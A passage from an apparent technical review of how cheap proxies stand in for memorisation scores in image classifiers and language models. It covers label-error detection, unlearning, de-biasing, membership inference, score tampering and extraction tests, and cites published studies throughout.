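| Input loss curvature | 0.989 | 0.49 |
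| Forgetting count | 0.300 | 0.59 |

Curvature finds errors almost as well as cumulative loss but tracks memorisation much less well. Forgetting counts are worse than chance at finding errors but track memorisation better than curvature does. The AUROC for forgetting counts comes from Maini and colleagues and the other figures from Ravikumar and colleagues, so different training schedules may explain part of the gap. Mean confidence had an AUROC of 0.860 for finding errors, well below that of curvature, but its Spearman correlation with the memorisation score on CIFAR-100 was 0.91, against 0.70 for curvature.

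A made-up detector shows how far apart the two can be. Suppose that a share e of the images have wrong labels, that these have the highest memorisation scores, and that the detector ranks all of them at the top and puts every other image in random order. Its AUROC is 1. By the rule for shuffled blocks, its expected Spearman correlation with the memorisation score is

1 − (1 − e)³

This is 0.03 when 1% of labels are wrong, 0.27 at 10% and 0.58 at 25%. A proxy can therefore detect every wrong label and still give almost no information about how much the network memorises the correctly labelled images.

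The inference is safer when errors make up most of what the network memorises, and the average memorisation score gives a rough idea of when that happens. A ResNet-32 on CIFAR-100 has an average score of about 0.29. If 10% of the 50,000 images are mislabelled and each scores close to 1, they contribute about 5,000 to the total score. The 45,000 correctly labelled images contribute about 13,000 if they are memorised as much as usual. The mislabelled images then make up only 28% of the total, and if just 1% of images are mislabelled, they make up about 3%.

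In the CIFAR-10 experiment by Jiang and colleagues, by contrast, the 12,500 planted labels contribute up to 12,500 to the total memorisation score. The clean images contribute only about 1,900 if their average score is 0.05, which is in line with the roughly 95% test accuracy of an ordinary network. Errors would then make up around 87% of the total, or somewhat less if the wrong labels also make the network generalise worse, so a proxy that finds them would capture most of the memorisation.

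Real datasets are usually nearer to the other extreme. Seedat and colleagues put the share of wrong labels in the original CIFAR-10 below 0.5%, which is fewer than 250 images. The average memorisation score is 0.05, so the scores for the whole dataset add up to about 2,500, and mislabelled images account for at most a tenth of that total.

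## Using a proxy in place of the score

Some methods take memorisation scores as an input, and few people would use them if they had to train hundreds of models first. Researchers have run these methods with proxies instead and measured how well they perform. This shows whether a proxy is useful, but a method can work well with a proxy for reasons unrelated to memorisation.

### Unlearning

Machine unlearning changes a trained network so that it behaves as if it had never trained on some of its data, called the forget set. A company might need this when a user asks it to delete their records, or when it discovers bad labels. The exact solution is to retrain from scratch on the remaining data. Approximate methods adjust the existing network with a little more training, and researchers judge them by how closely the result matches a retrained network.

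Zhao, Kurmanji and colleagues (2024), in *What makes unlearning hard and what to do about it*, found that most unlearning methods do worse when the forget set is more memorised. The definition of memorisation makes this likely, because the original network already behaves like a retrained one on an image with a score near 0, whereas unlearning has to change the network's prediction on an image with a score near 1.

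SalUn showed the opposite pattern. It gives the forget set random labels and trains on them, changing only the weights that matter most for those images. It did well on highly memorised images, which a retrained network gets wrong anyway, but badly on images with low memorisation scores. A retrained network would get those right, and SalUn made the network misclassify them.

Since different methods suit different images, Zhao and colleagues proposed RUM, the refined-unlearning meta-algorithm:

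1. Sort the forget set into groups with low, medium and high memorisation scores.
2. Choose an unlearning method for each group.
3. Unlearn the groups in that order, treating any group still waiting as data to keep.

They score the result with a "tug-of-war" measure:

ToW = (1 − gap on the forget set) × (1 − gap on the remaining data) × (1 − gap on test data)

Each gap is the difference in accuracy between the unlearned network and a retrained one, so 1 is a perfect match. In one CIFAR-10 experiment, the retrained network correctly classified 50.4% of the forget set, 100% of the remaining data and 84.2% of the test data. The unlearned network's accuracies were 56.2%, 99.5% and 82.3%, which gives 0.942 × 0.995 × 0.981, or 0.92.

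On CIFAR-10, fine-tuning, which continues training on the remaining data, scored 0.849 when it handled the whole forget set at once and 0.937 when it handled the sorted groups in turn. It scored 0.712 with three random groups, so the gain came from the sorting rather than from working in stages. The best combination scored 0.965. It left the low group alone, used fine-tuning for the medium group and used SalUn for the high group.

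Zhao and Triantafillou then replaced the memorisation score with mean confidence, binary accuracy or holdout retraining, and used the same unlearning method for all three groups. In the table, L1-sparse is fine-tuning with a penalty that pushes weights towards zero, and NegGrad+ raises the loss on the forget set while lowering it on the rest. The figures for the memorisation score come from Zhao and colleagues.

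| Setting | Memorisation score | Mean confidence | Binary accuracy | Holdout retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, fine-tuning | 0.937 | 0.919 | 0.908 | 0.920 |
| CIFAR-10, L1-sparse | 0.900 | 0.907 | 0.899 | 0.920 |
| CIFAR-10, NegGrad+ | 0.879 | 0.880 | 0.868 | 0.901 |
| CIFAR-10, SalUn | 0.887 | 0.859 | 0.892 | 0.956 |
| CIFAR-100, fine-tuning | 0.784 | 0.863 | 0.863 | 0.846 |
| CIFAR-100, L1-sparse | 0.883 | 0.908 | 0.897 | 0.867 |
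| CIFAR-100, NegGrad+ | 0.921 | 0.890 | 0.900 | 0.966 |
| CIFAR-100, SalUn | 0.614 | 0.656 | 0.673 | 0.696 |

The proxies beat the memorisation score in 15 of the 24 comparisons. Holdout retraining beat it in six of eight, although it had the weakest correlation with the score of the three proxies. RUM's results therefore don't measure how closely a proxy tracks memorisation. If they did, no proxy could beat the score itself, and holdout retraining should have done worst.

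The main problem is that the columns describe different tasks. Zhao and Triantafillou built each forget set from the 1,000 images with the lowest, the middle and the highest values of the proxy under test. On CIFAR-10, a retrained network classified 50% of the mean-confidence set correctly, 47% of the binary-accuracy set and 63% of the holdout-retraining set. The last set therefore contained more images that a network can label without training on them, and less memorisation to undo. The original network, which fits nearly all its training images, would score about 0.50, 0.47 and 0.63 on the three tasks before any unlearning, so holdout retraining started from a higher score.

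A better comparison is with the same method applied to the same forget set in one go. Averaged over the four methods, sorting by the memorisation score added 0.11 on CIFAR-10, and sorting by the proxies added 0.08 to 0.13. On CIFAR-100, the score added 0.06 and the proxies added 0.06 to 0.09. Each figure comes from three runs, often with a margin of ±0.03 or more, so these differences are too small to rank the score and the proxies.

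The proxies seem good enough for this job, but the job is easy, because even a rough ranking separates images from the two ends and the middle of a list of 45,000. A harder and more realistic test would use one fixed forget set, as a real deletion request does, and change only the score that sorts it.

RUM's best version on CIFAR-10 does nothing to the low group, so if a proxy wrongly puts a memorised image there, the image is never unlearned. This could happen to images like the ostriches that Baldock and colleagues found, which look easy once a network has trained on them but which other networks misclassify. Zhao and Triantafillou did not test this risk, because they applied an unlearning method to every group.

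A proxy can be recomputed after every deletion, which would hardly be possible with the real memorisation score. Zhao and Triantafillou unlearned 3,000 CIFAR-10 images in each of five successive rounds, recomputing the holdout retraining proxy each time. NegGrad+ scored 0.901 with sorting and 0.771 without in the first round, but 0.893 and 0.890 in the fifth. They attribute the smaller gap to the early rounds, which removed the most memorised images and left later forget sets more uniform. By the fifth round, a third of the training set was gone, far more than ordinary deletion requests would remove.

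### Removing bias from a dataset

In Waterbirds, a dataset of bird photographs, most landbirds appear on land and most waterbirds on water. A network can do well on average by recognising the background but fail on a landbird over water. The usual test is worst-group accuracy, the network's accuracy on the combination of label and background where it does worst.

*Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* argues that any single score based on the loss will mostly reflect the background in a dataset where most birds appear against the background typical of their class. In its analysis of a simplified two-class model, if the background is a strong enough clue, the expected loss early in training is below ln 2 (0.69, the loss from guessing) for every image with the usual background and above it for every other image, however easy or hard the bird is. The memorisation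 score would probably also mostly reflect the background, since a network that had never trained on a landbird over water might well call it a waterbird. The proxy may therefore match the memorisation score here and still be unhelpful for choosing data.

The remedy is to compute cumulative sample loss twice:

1. Train a deliberately biased network. After each epoch, give more weight to the images with the lowest loss, so that the network concentrates on the easy clue.
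2. Freeze it and train another network whose outputs are added to the logarithm of the biased network's probabilities. The new network then has most to gain by learning what the background can't explain.
3. Record each image's cumulative loss in both networks. The loss from step 1 indicates whether the image lacks the usual background, and the loss from step 2 indicates how hard the bird is.

The method first keeps images with a high loss in step 1. It then fills the remaining places with images that have the usual background, chosen by their loss from step 2. An ordinary network then trains on the selected 10% of the data. The table gives its worst-group accuracy on four datasets, alongside the results for two other ways of choosing 10%. Unlike the new method, the balanced selection uses group labels, which mark the images that have the unusual background.

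| Dataset | All the data | Random 10% | Balanced 10%, groups known | Two-stage loss, 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 81.2% | 62.2% | 92.7% | 91.9% |
| Coloured MNIST | 56.6% | 1.8% | 71.7% | 83.4% |
| MetaShift | 73.2% | 66.0% | 70.1% | 79.4% |
| UrbanCars | 66.0% | 51.1% | 84.0% | 84.3% |

These are large improvements, though average accuracy on Waterbirds fell from 98.0% to 92.8%. Much of the benefit seems to come from finding the minority groups, since picking images at random from known groups works about as well on Waterbirds and UrbanCars. The method did better than this random selection on the other two datasets, where the loss from step 2 may have helped, but the balanced result on coloured MNIST varied a lot between runs (±14 points).

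The method borrows cumulative loss from research on memorisation, but its success doesn't depend on the link between the two. The paper checks the scores by comparing them with the cumulative loss of networks trained on the bird alone or the background alone. For the 100 images with the hardest birds, the cosine similarity was 0.92. This supports treating the two losses as measures of what is difficult for a network, which is all the method needs.

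### Hardness as a filter

Researchers can also use a proxy to select which examples to score by retraining. This takes less compute than scoring every example, but the result then depends on the proxy's assumptions.

Oh, Kwark and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of a Failure*, compared networks trained to detect prostate tumours in infrared images with networks trained on ordinary stained slides of the same tissue. The infrared images contain more information, yet the networks trained on them had lower test accuracy (76.4% against 83.9%) and a wider gap between training and test accuracy (11.2 points against 6.2). Oh and colleagues wanted to know whether the infrared networks were memorising individual images or relying on misleading patterns shared by many images.

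Oh and colleagues ranked the training images by the average of seven hardness scores, including learning speed, forgetting counts and prediction depth. They then removed the hardest 5%, retrained, and measured how much accuracy fell on the removed images. They assumed that the networks memorised little or nothing of the other 95%, or at least that memorisation there differed little between stained slides and infrared images. Accuracy fell by 4.9 points more for stained slides than for infrared images, and removing the hard images raised the infrared networks' test accuracy by 2.4 points. They conclude that the infrared networks memorise less and rely more on shared misleading patterns.

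Even if every image in the hardest 5% had a memorisation score of 1, they would add only 0.05 to the average over the training set. The infrared gap is 0.112, so at least 0.06 of it comes from elsewhere. Some of that is probably due to differences between patients, because the test images came from people who were not in the training set. The rest could be slight memorisation across the other 95% of images. The measurement provides no evidence against this because the filter excluded those images.

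The hardest images are also poorly suited to measuring memorisation in these networks, which stopped well short of fitting their training data. Oh and colleagues note that accuracy on the hard images was low even when those images were in the training set. The infrared networks fitted fewer training images (87.6% against 90.1%), so the filter may have selected more images that these networks never fitted, which would lower their measured memorisation.

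Removing the whole group at once causes an error in the other direction. If two neighbouring pieces of tissue are both in the hard 5%, training on either could have helped the network classify the other, but both have been removed. The accuracy drop then measures dependence on the group, which can be larger than dependence on any single image. As a control, removing a random 5% of images from the same folds would test whether the accuracy drop outside the filter is negligible.

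### Privacy and membership inference

Membership inference means working out whether a particular example was in a model's training data. The simplest test guesses "member" whenever the loss on the example is below some cut-off, since networks usually have a lower loss on data they trained on. A low loss is weak evidence of membership because the example may be easy rather than memorised.

Suppose a network's loss on a photo of an ordinary sunflower is 0.01 if it trained on the photo and 0.02 if it didn't, and its loss on a photo of a forest that looks like a road is 0.1 with training and 4 without. A loss cut-off of 0.05 labels the sunflower a member and the forest a non-member, whether or not the network trained on them. But a loss of 0.1 on the forest is very strong evidence of membership, because networks that didn't train on it have a loss of 4.

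Stronger attacks get that comparison by training "shadow models", some with the image and some without it. LiRA, the likelihood ratio attack of Nicholas Carlini and colleagues, fits one bell curve to the image's scores from the models trained with it and another to its scores from the models trained without it. It then checks under which curve the score from the model under attack is more likely.

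The memorisation score uses the same comparison. For a given image, an attacker who guesses "member" whenever the network labels the image correctly is right with probability p if the image was in the training set, and wrong with probability q if it wasn't, where p is the in-sample accuracy and q the held-out accuracy. The attacker's advantage, p − q, equals the memorisation score.

An image's memorisation score doesn't always match how easily an attacker can tell that it was in the training set. An image that every network labels correctly scores 0, but a slightly lower loss in networks trained on it might still reveal its membership. An image with p = 1 and q = 0.5 scores 0.5, but inferring membership from a correct label alone is risky, because half the networks that never trained on the image also label it correctly. Attackers who want to be certain need images with q close to 0.

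### Average tests and the worst-exposed records

Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading*, showed that an average can greatly understate the risk to individual examples. They ran LiRA on CIFAR-10, letting it wrongly flag at most 0.1% of the images outside the training set. Over the whole dataset, it identified 4% of the training images. They then used 20,000 trained models to work out the identification rate for each image separately, under the same limit. For the most exposed image, the rate was 99.9%.

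Their extreme example is a procedure that reveals only whether one fixed image was in its training set. That image has no privacy, yet an attack's success rate, averaged over a dataset D, is at most 1/|D| above its false-alarm rate. With 50,000 images, the gap is at most 0.002 percentage points, and adding more images makes the procedure look even safer.

The most exposed images in CIFAR-10 were mislabelled, ambiguous or atypical, such as people labelled "truck" or a boat on land. Averaging over the 500 most exposed images gave only 63%, because the rates fall quickly down the ranking. Aerni and colleagues therefore recommend planting 500 images with random wrong labels in the training data and testing the attack on those. With 64 models, this came close to the result for the single most exposed image.

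A stricter test of five published or widely assumed defences showed that earlier evaluations had understated leakage by a factor of about ten. Two of the five use distillation, which trains a student network on a teacher's outputs. Lukasik and colleagues found that distillation lowers memorisation scores, but lower scores do not guarantee protection for the records that remain most exposed.

The same criticism applies to the privacy results for unlearning. Zhao and Triantafillou also computed a version of ToW that replaces accuracy on the forget set with the share of forget-set images that an attack classifies as unseen. An unlearned network can match a retrained one on that share even if a few of the forget-set images remain easy to identify as training data.

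### Finding exposed records from the training log

Pollock, Shilov and colleagues (2024), in *Free Record-Level Privacy Risk Evaluation Through Artifact-Based Methods*, tried to find the most exposed records without shadow models. They trained a network on 25,000 CIFAR-10 images for 100 epochs, recorded every image's loss after each epoch, and scored each image by the interquartile range of its losses (the 75th percentile minus the 25th). For reference, they ran LiRA with 256 shadow models, which identified 2,435 of the images at a false-alarm rate of 0.1%.

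| Images flagged | Exposed, by interquartile range | Share of all exposed images found | Exposed, by final loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 92% | 9% | 21% |
| 750 | 83% | 26% | 20% |
| 1,250 | 76% | 39% | 20% |

About 10% of the images were exposed, so final loss did only twice as well as picking at random. The interquartile range did far better, and with 250 flags it also reached 97% on CIFAR-100. The extra computation was negligible unless the losses needed a separate pass, in which case it was about 20% of training time.

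The interquartile range works because it separates images that the network fitted after a long period of high loss from images that it never fitted. Suppose an image has a loss of 4 for 60 epochs and 0.05 for the remaining 40. Its interquartile range is 3.95 and its cumulative loss is 242. An image whose loss stays at 4 for all 100 epochs has a range of 0 and a cumulative loss of 400, so cumulative loss ranks it higher although the network hasn't memorised it. Pollock and colleagues' networks fitted over 99% of their training images, which may be why average loss, which gives the same ranking as cumulative loss, also reached a precision above 90% in their tests.

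This definition would miss late memorisation, though. If the network fits an image only in the last quarter of training, both percentiles fall in the high-loss period and the range is close to 0.

The 1,250 flagged images included 39% of the exposed ones, so the list missed about 1,500 exposed images. That is good enough for finding examples of what a model leaks or making a shortlist for a full attack, but the missed images matter more than the flagged ones when deciding whether a model is safe to release. The score also has no natural cut-off, as Pollock and colleagues acknowledge, so it ranks the records but doesn't show how many are at risk.

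### Deliberate distortion

All of these uses assume that nobody is trying to influence the scores. That may not hold where money depends on the scores. Some researchers have proposed pricing training data by memorisation score, reasoning that examples a model depends on are worth more. A seller would then profit from data with high scores.

Do, Chandrasekaran and Alabi (2025), in *Efficiently Attacking Memorization Scores*, tested whether a seller could raise the scores by tampering with a few images. The tampering worked on every proxy they tried, including mean confidence and input loss curvature, and on the memorisation score itself, which they estimated with 100 models. Test accuracy did not fall significantly when they attacked the proxies. With ten altered images and a VGG-11 network, the average memorisation score of those images rose by 0.62 on MNIST, from 0.01, and by 0.43 on CIFAR-10,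 from 0.23.

The effect on the true score shrank as the number of altered images grew. With a ResNet-18 on MNIST, the gain fell from 0.51 for ten images to 0.36 for a hundred, perhaps because the altered images became similar enough for the network to generalise between them. The gain in the confidence proxy rose from 0.67 to 0.85. The two scales aren't comparable, but the opposite trends suggest that a buyer who relied on the proxy would miss the shrinking effect on the true score.

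Using the score itself instead of a proxy would not solve the buyer's problem. The network does memorise the altered images, so their high scores are correct, but that doesn't make the images worth buying.

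## Generative models, where low loss can mark ordinary text

In an image classifier, the memorised pictures are the hard ones. The proxies work because the network fits these pictures late and their loss stays high for much of the run. People who look for memorised text in a language model usually treat a very low loss as the warning sign instead. Both approaches are valid because they use different definitions of memorisation, which rank the same texts differently.

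A language model reads text as a string of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts each one from those before it. Its loss on a text is the average of −ln p over the tokens, where p is the probability it gave to the token that came next. Researchers often report the perplexity, which is e raised to the loss. The perplexity is 1 if the model gave every token a probability of 1, and 20 if it gave every token a probability of 1/20, as in a uniform choice among 20 tokens.

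### A licence text and a phone number

The usual test for extractable memorisation gives the model the first 50 tokens of a training text, has it continue by always choosing the most probable next token, and checks whether the next 50 tokens match the original exactly. It requires only the finished model. Counterfactual memorisation applies the memorisation score to text. *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models* (Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues, 2021) defines it as how accurately models predict a document after training on it, minus how accurately they predict it after training without it. Accuracy is the share of tokens for which the model's top guess is right.

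Here are both tests on four invented cases:

| Text | Accuracy with it in training | Accuracy without it | Counterfactual score | Extractable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software licence, copied thousands of times | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 | Yes |
| Phone number on one page, learned | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.9 | Yes |
| Phone number on one page, not learned | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 | No |
| News report on one page | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.4 | No |

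The definitions give different results for the licence. A model can recite it from its opening words, yet deleting any one copy changes nothing because thousands of others remain. The learned phone number has a single source, and without that page the model can only guess each digit, with a one in ten chance of being right. The model has learned many of the news report's names and figures, but the report fails the extraction test because one wrong token in 50 is enough to fail.

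Judging what a released model will print requires the extractable measure, while judging whether deleting a document would help requires the counterfactual one.

Extractable text almost always has a very low loss after training. If the model's top guess has a 90% chance of being right at each token, independently of the others, it gets 50 in a row right only 0.5% of the time. At 99% per token, it does so 61% of the time. A low final loss is therefore a good sign that a text is extractable, but it doesn't distinguish a standard licence from someone's phone number.

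### Counterfactual scores in text

Zhang and colleagues measured the counterfactual score on news articles, general web pages and English Wikipedia. For each collection they trained 400 transformers of about 112 million weights for 60 epochs, each on a random quarter of about 2.1 million documents, so about 100 models had trained on any given document and about 300 had not. The models were far from interpolating their training data. On the news articles, their top guess was right for 47.6% of training tokens and 31.1% of validation tokens. The average score roughly equals the gap between these two accuracies, so it was about 0.16 or 0.17. The gap was almost the same for the other two collections.

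The highest scores went to unconventional documents, such as text in capitals, tables and pages that mix languages. An old press release entirely in capitals scored 0.65. News reports of specific events came next. Machine-written notes on stock options, which differ in little more than the company and the prices, scored about 0.036. Roughly 38,000 of the news articles had at least one near-duplicate, and among these the correlation between the score and the number of near-duplicates was −0.39. With extraction-style measures, by contrast, memorisation increases with the number of copies.

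Neither the easiest nor the hardest documents scored high, partly because of how the score is calculated. The score is the difference between a document's two accuracies, and Zhang and colleagues call their sum the document's simplicity. Since both accuracies lie between 0 and 1, the difference can't exceed the sum or 2 minus the sum, so a document with a simplicity of 0.2 or 1.8 scores at most 0.2. The hardest documents, often badly formatted or in a foreign language, also scored low because even the models that trained on them never learned them. Small image networks that don't fit all their training labels have the same problem.

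In *Memorisation Cartography*, Dankers, Titov and Hupkes (2023) ran the nearest equivalent of the image-proxy tests, using machine translation from English into five languages. For each language, they trained 40 models on random halves of a million sentence pairs. Scores from 20 of the models correlated at 0.94 with scores from the other 20.

Two of their examples show that models memorise some bad translations but not others. One pairs "She's not a child anymore" with a German sentence meaning "You spoiled the child, Matthew". Models couldn't produce the German sentence even after training on the pair, so its memorisation score is low. The other pairs "Is this a hunting game?" with the Dutch for "Is this a game?". Models could produce the Dutch sentence, but only if they had trained on the pair. The noisiest pairs are therefore not the memorised ones, and a proxy that equates persistently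 high loss with memorisation would rank the two examples the wrong way round.

Dankers and colleagues then trained a small network to predict the score from 28 properties of the text, including sentence length and word frequency. The frequency of the rarest token in the translation was one of the strongest predictors, with a Spearman correlation of −0.46. After training on English–German scores, the network made predictions that correlated at about 0.7 with the true scores, for the other languages as well. Adding six signals from a single training run improved the predictions further. These signals include the mean and spread of the translation's probability over the epochs and a count of forgetting. Another is the final probability minus the mean over the run, which is large for a pair the model learns late and small for one it learns at once or never learns. Cumulative loss misses this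 distinction. Training the network required real scores that took 40 models to compute, but the proxy carries over to new data.

*Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect* (2024), a study of why models reproduce text, also found that rare tokens predict "recollection", its term for reproduced text that is neither heavily repeated nor predictable. According to the paper, counterfactual memorisation probably falls mostly in that group.

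### What models reproduce word for word

Extraction tests give the opposite picture. Borkar, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *Memorization Dynamics in Knowledge Distillation for Language Models*, fine-tuned a 12-billion-weight Pythia model on a million web texts, then used it as the teacher for a 1.4-billion-weight student, which learned to match the teacher's probabilities. They also trained a baseline of the student's size on the texts in the ordinary way, and repeated the experiment with two other model families. The table shows the share of training texts that each model reproduced word for word:

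| Model | Pythia | OLMo-2 | Qwen-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 0.33% | 8.90% | 3.45% |
| Baseline | 0.17% | 0.40% | 0.86% |
| Student | 0.07% | 0.09% | 0.26% |

The Pythia student reproduced 706 texts, 676 of which the teacher and the baseline both reproduced too. Borkar and colleagues call these shared texts easy to memorise. These texts had lower perplexity than other training texts and lower zlib entropy, which is a text's size after compression. Boilerplate and repeated phrases compress well, so they have low entropy.

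Such texts should be easier to extract because the model has less to learn from the training copy. If it can already guess 45 of the next 50 tokens, it has to learn only five, whereas for an unusual text it may have to learn most of them. The web texts contained no repeated sequences, so exact duplicates can't explain this, although phrases and templates can still recur from page to page.

Models of different sizes within one family reproduced largely the same easy texts, but Pythia, OLMo-2 and Qwen-3 had no such texts in common, although all three tended to reproduce low-entropy text. The families also tokenise text differently, so a 50-token opening may end at a different word in each, which would make exact overlap less likely.

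Borkar and colleagues could predict before distillation which 706 texts the student would memorise, using only the teacher's perplexity and the zlib entropy, with an AUROC of 0.9998. The test set had one memorised text for every three others, and 99.4% of the flagged texts were memorised. This precision implies a false-positive rate of about 0.2% on ordinary texts. In the full million, that would be about 2,000 false positives alongside 706 memorised texts, so only about a quarter of the flagged texts would be memorised, though the list would still be short enough to check. When the researchers deleted the 706 texts and repeated the distillation, the student reproduced only four new ones.

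Distillation also changed which kinds of text a model reproduces. The baseline and the teacher both reproduced 696 texts that the student did not. The teacher's predictions for these texts were confident at every token. The baseline gave the right words a high probability, but its predictions remained uncertain overall. Borkar and colleagues interpret this as forced memorisation, since ordinary training rewards only the exact next token. The student could instead copy a spread-out set of probabilities, so its predictions stayed uncertain and it didn't reproduce the texts. This agrees with the image experiments, where distillation mostly lowered the scores of pictures whose labels a small network could fit only by memorising.

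The protection is weaker when the student trains on text that the teacher generates. Of 1,955 texts that the teacher reproduced and the baseline did not, the student that matched the teacher's probabilities reproduced 18, and a student trained on the teacher's continuations reproduced 50. The difference is not surprising, because the second student trains on the original wording whenever the teacher completes a training text word for word.

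These counts all include text the models would have reproduced anyway. A text that the base model could complete before fine-tuning counts as memorised, just as the licence does.

### Using the order of training

*Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles*, by Pietro Lesci and colleagues, estimates the missing counterfactual without training a second model. Large language models usually pass through their data once, so each batch is unseen text until the model reaches it. The makers of the Pythia series published a copy of each model at every thousandth training step, including copies from before the model reached a particular batch.

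Take the model's log-likelihood on a batch (the negative of its loss) just before it trains on that batch, and again at some later step. Part of the improvement would have happened anyway, because the model gets better at text in general. The improvement over the same period on validation texts, which the model never trains on, estimates that part. With invented figures per token:

| | Just before training on the batch | Later | Change |
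|---|---|---|---|
| The batch | −2.60 | −2.20 | +0.40 |
| Validation texts | −2.50 | −2.25 | +0.25 |

The estimated effect of training on the batch is 0.40 − 0.25 = 0.15. Comparing only the later values would give 0.05, which is too low because this batch was harder than the validation texts to begin with. Economists call the method difference-in-differences.

Lesci and colleagues' method assumes that, without training on a batch, the model would have improved as much on that batch as on the validation texts. It also assumes that training on a batch has no effect before it happens. The method gives an average for a group of texts, not a score for each text. Lesci and colleagues sampled 100 texts for every thousand training steps, plus 2,000 validation texts, from a version of the data without duplicates.

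They found that the immediate effect of training on a batch was stronger early in the run and rose and fell with the learning rate. Much of this effect then faded, and what remained levelled off after about 25,000 further steps. By the end of the pass, the model had retained the most from the batches it trained on last.

They also show that the extraction test is a counterfactual estimate that assumes a model trained without the example would have zero probability of producing it. This is reasonable for a long, complicated text, which a model would hardly ever produce word for word by chance. For the licence, the test gives 1 − 0 = 1, but the correct value is 1 − 1 = 0.

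### Correcting for text the model would predict anyway

Tiwari, Trachtenberg and Suh (2026), in *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization*, correct the extraction test using only the finished model. They split a training text into an opening (the prefix) and a continuation (the suffix), and compute

ratio = P(suffix after its own prefix) / average P(suffix after random prefixes from the training data)

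A model might give "John Doe" a probability of 0.3 after "The murder was committed by" simply because the name is a common placeholder. If the name has an average probability of 0.1 after random prefixes, the ratio of the two probabilities is 3. An obscure name with the same 0.3 after its own prefix but 0.0001 after random ones has a ratio of 3,000. Tiwari and colleagues count a text as memorised when the suffix is probable enough after its prefix and the ratio passes a threshold, which they set for each model using suffixes known to be easy. In real texts, "Saginaw Bay" after "and is a tributary to" had a ratio of 2.9, while a computer part number in a list had a ratio of 1,560.

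Of the texts that passed the ordinary extraction test with the largest OPT and Llama models, between 55% and 90% failed the stricter, corrected test. Even in a set of texts that each occur only once in the training data, around 40% failed.

There is less evidence that the ratio tracks the counterfactual score. Tiwari and colleagues trained 124-million-weight models on Wikipedia text and retrained without each of 50 chosen texts in turn. The Pearson correlation between the two measures was 0.71 and the Spearman correlation was 0.65. They describe the ratio as a way to rank texts, not as a calibrated substitute for the counterfactual score.

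The ratio can be misleadingly high or low. A model needs no memory of a particular text to continue a count from 1 to 50 with "51, 52, 53", but that suffix is very rare after random prefixes, so the ratio is enormous. The correction discounts suffixes that are common overall, but not ones that are predictable from their own prefix. The ratio can also be too low, because it can't exceed 1 divided by the suffix's average probability. If a single web page links a common name to a medical condition, the model may have learned that link from the page alone, but the name's popularity still limits the ratio.

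The average probability of a rare suffix is also hard to estimate. Tiwari and colleagues average over 5,000 random prefixes and repeat this five times. If a suffix's average probability is 0.0001, and all of it comes from a few prefixes that make the suffix nearly certain, the standard error of one such average is about 0.00014, larger than the probability itself.

Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Interplay between Memorization and Learning in Large Language Models*, make the counterfactual stricter instead of cheaper. A model that trains for many epochs without a given text first gets better at predicting it, as it learns the language, and then worse, as it overfits to other texts. The ordinary counterfactual score counts that later decline as memorisation of the missing text. Their contextual memorisation compares the training loss with the lowest loss that the text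 ever reaches in the model trained without it:

score = (lowest loss without the text − loss with it) / lowest loss without the text

The score is 0 until the loss with the text falls below that minimum. In this invented run, the minimum is 0.8, at epoch 4:

| Epoch | Loss, trained with the text | Loss, trained without it | Counterfactual score | Contextual score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0 | 0 |
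| 2 | 1.2 | 1.4 | 0.14 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.10 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| 6 | 0.2 | 1.6 | 0.88 | 0.75 |

The counterfactual score in the table is also relative. It is the difference between the losses with and without the text in training, at the same epoch, divided by the loss without it. Contextual memorisation never starts before counterfactual memorisation and never exceeds it.

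Ghosh and colleagues tested the definitions of memorisation on artificial languages, where a known grammar generates every string. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on data that included three strings of different frequency. With a fixed loss cut-off of 0.2, the most frequent string counted as memorised first, at epoch 6, and the others at epochs 10 and 12. The counterfactual and contextual measures both reversed that order. A frequent string shares more grammar rules with other strings, so a model predicts it fairly well without training on it. Its loss therefore takes longer to drop below the level it would have without that training.

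Measuring contextual memorisation directly would require retraining the model for every string, with that string left out. Ghosh and colleagues avoid this by using a test string of the same frequency instead. That works in a language whose grammar fixes each string's frequency, but most sentences in ordinary text occur once, and it isn't obvious which unseen sentence is equally easy to learn.

### Compressible text after the correction

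The link between low entropy and memorisation needs the same correction, and Borkar, Mireshghallah and Smith (2026) supply part of it in *Predicting Memorization Before Fine-Tuning Language Models*. They fine-tuned models from three families for one epoch on a million 128-token texts from each of six sources, then ran the extraction test with 50 tokens of prompt and 50 of continuation. They excluded duplicates, near-duplicates and every text that the base model could already reproduce, which left the texts that the models could reproduce because of fine-tuning.

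The aim was to predict these texts from the base model alone, before fine-tuning. The table shows the AUROC for Pythia-1.4B with different kinds of feature. Loss features are perplexity and how much the loss varies from token to token. Gradient features include how far the loss on a text falls after one trial training step on it.

| Source | Memorised | zlib entropy | Loss | Gradient | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
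| FineWeb (web pages) | 0.015% | 0.615 | 0.962 | 0.996 | 0.997 |
| PG-19 (books) | 0.053% | 0.603 | 0.995 | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| OpenWebMath (mathematics) | 0.31% | 0.738 | 0.927 | 0.950 | 0.983 |
| The Stack (code) | 2.56% | 0.633 | 0.897 | 0.932 | 0.944 |
| WildChat (chatbot conversations) | 4.09% | 0.777 | 0.865 | 0.822 | 0.900 |
| Enron (emails) | 4.59% | 0.657 | 0.970 | 0.980 | 0.985 |

Zlib entropy, the strongest single predictor in the distillation study, is close to useless here on web pages and books. Across the three model families, its AUROC on the six sources ranged from 0.46 to 0.78. The two studies differ in other ways, so this isn't a clean test of the exclusions, but it suggests that much of the apparent link between compressible text and memorisation came from text the model could have produced anyway.

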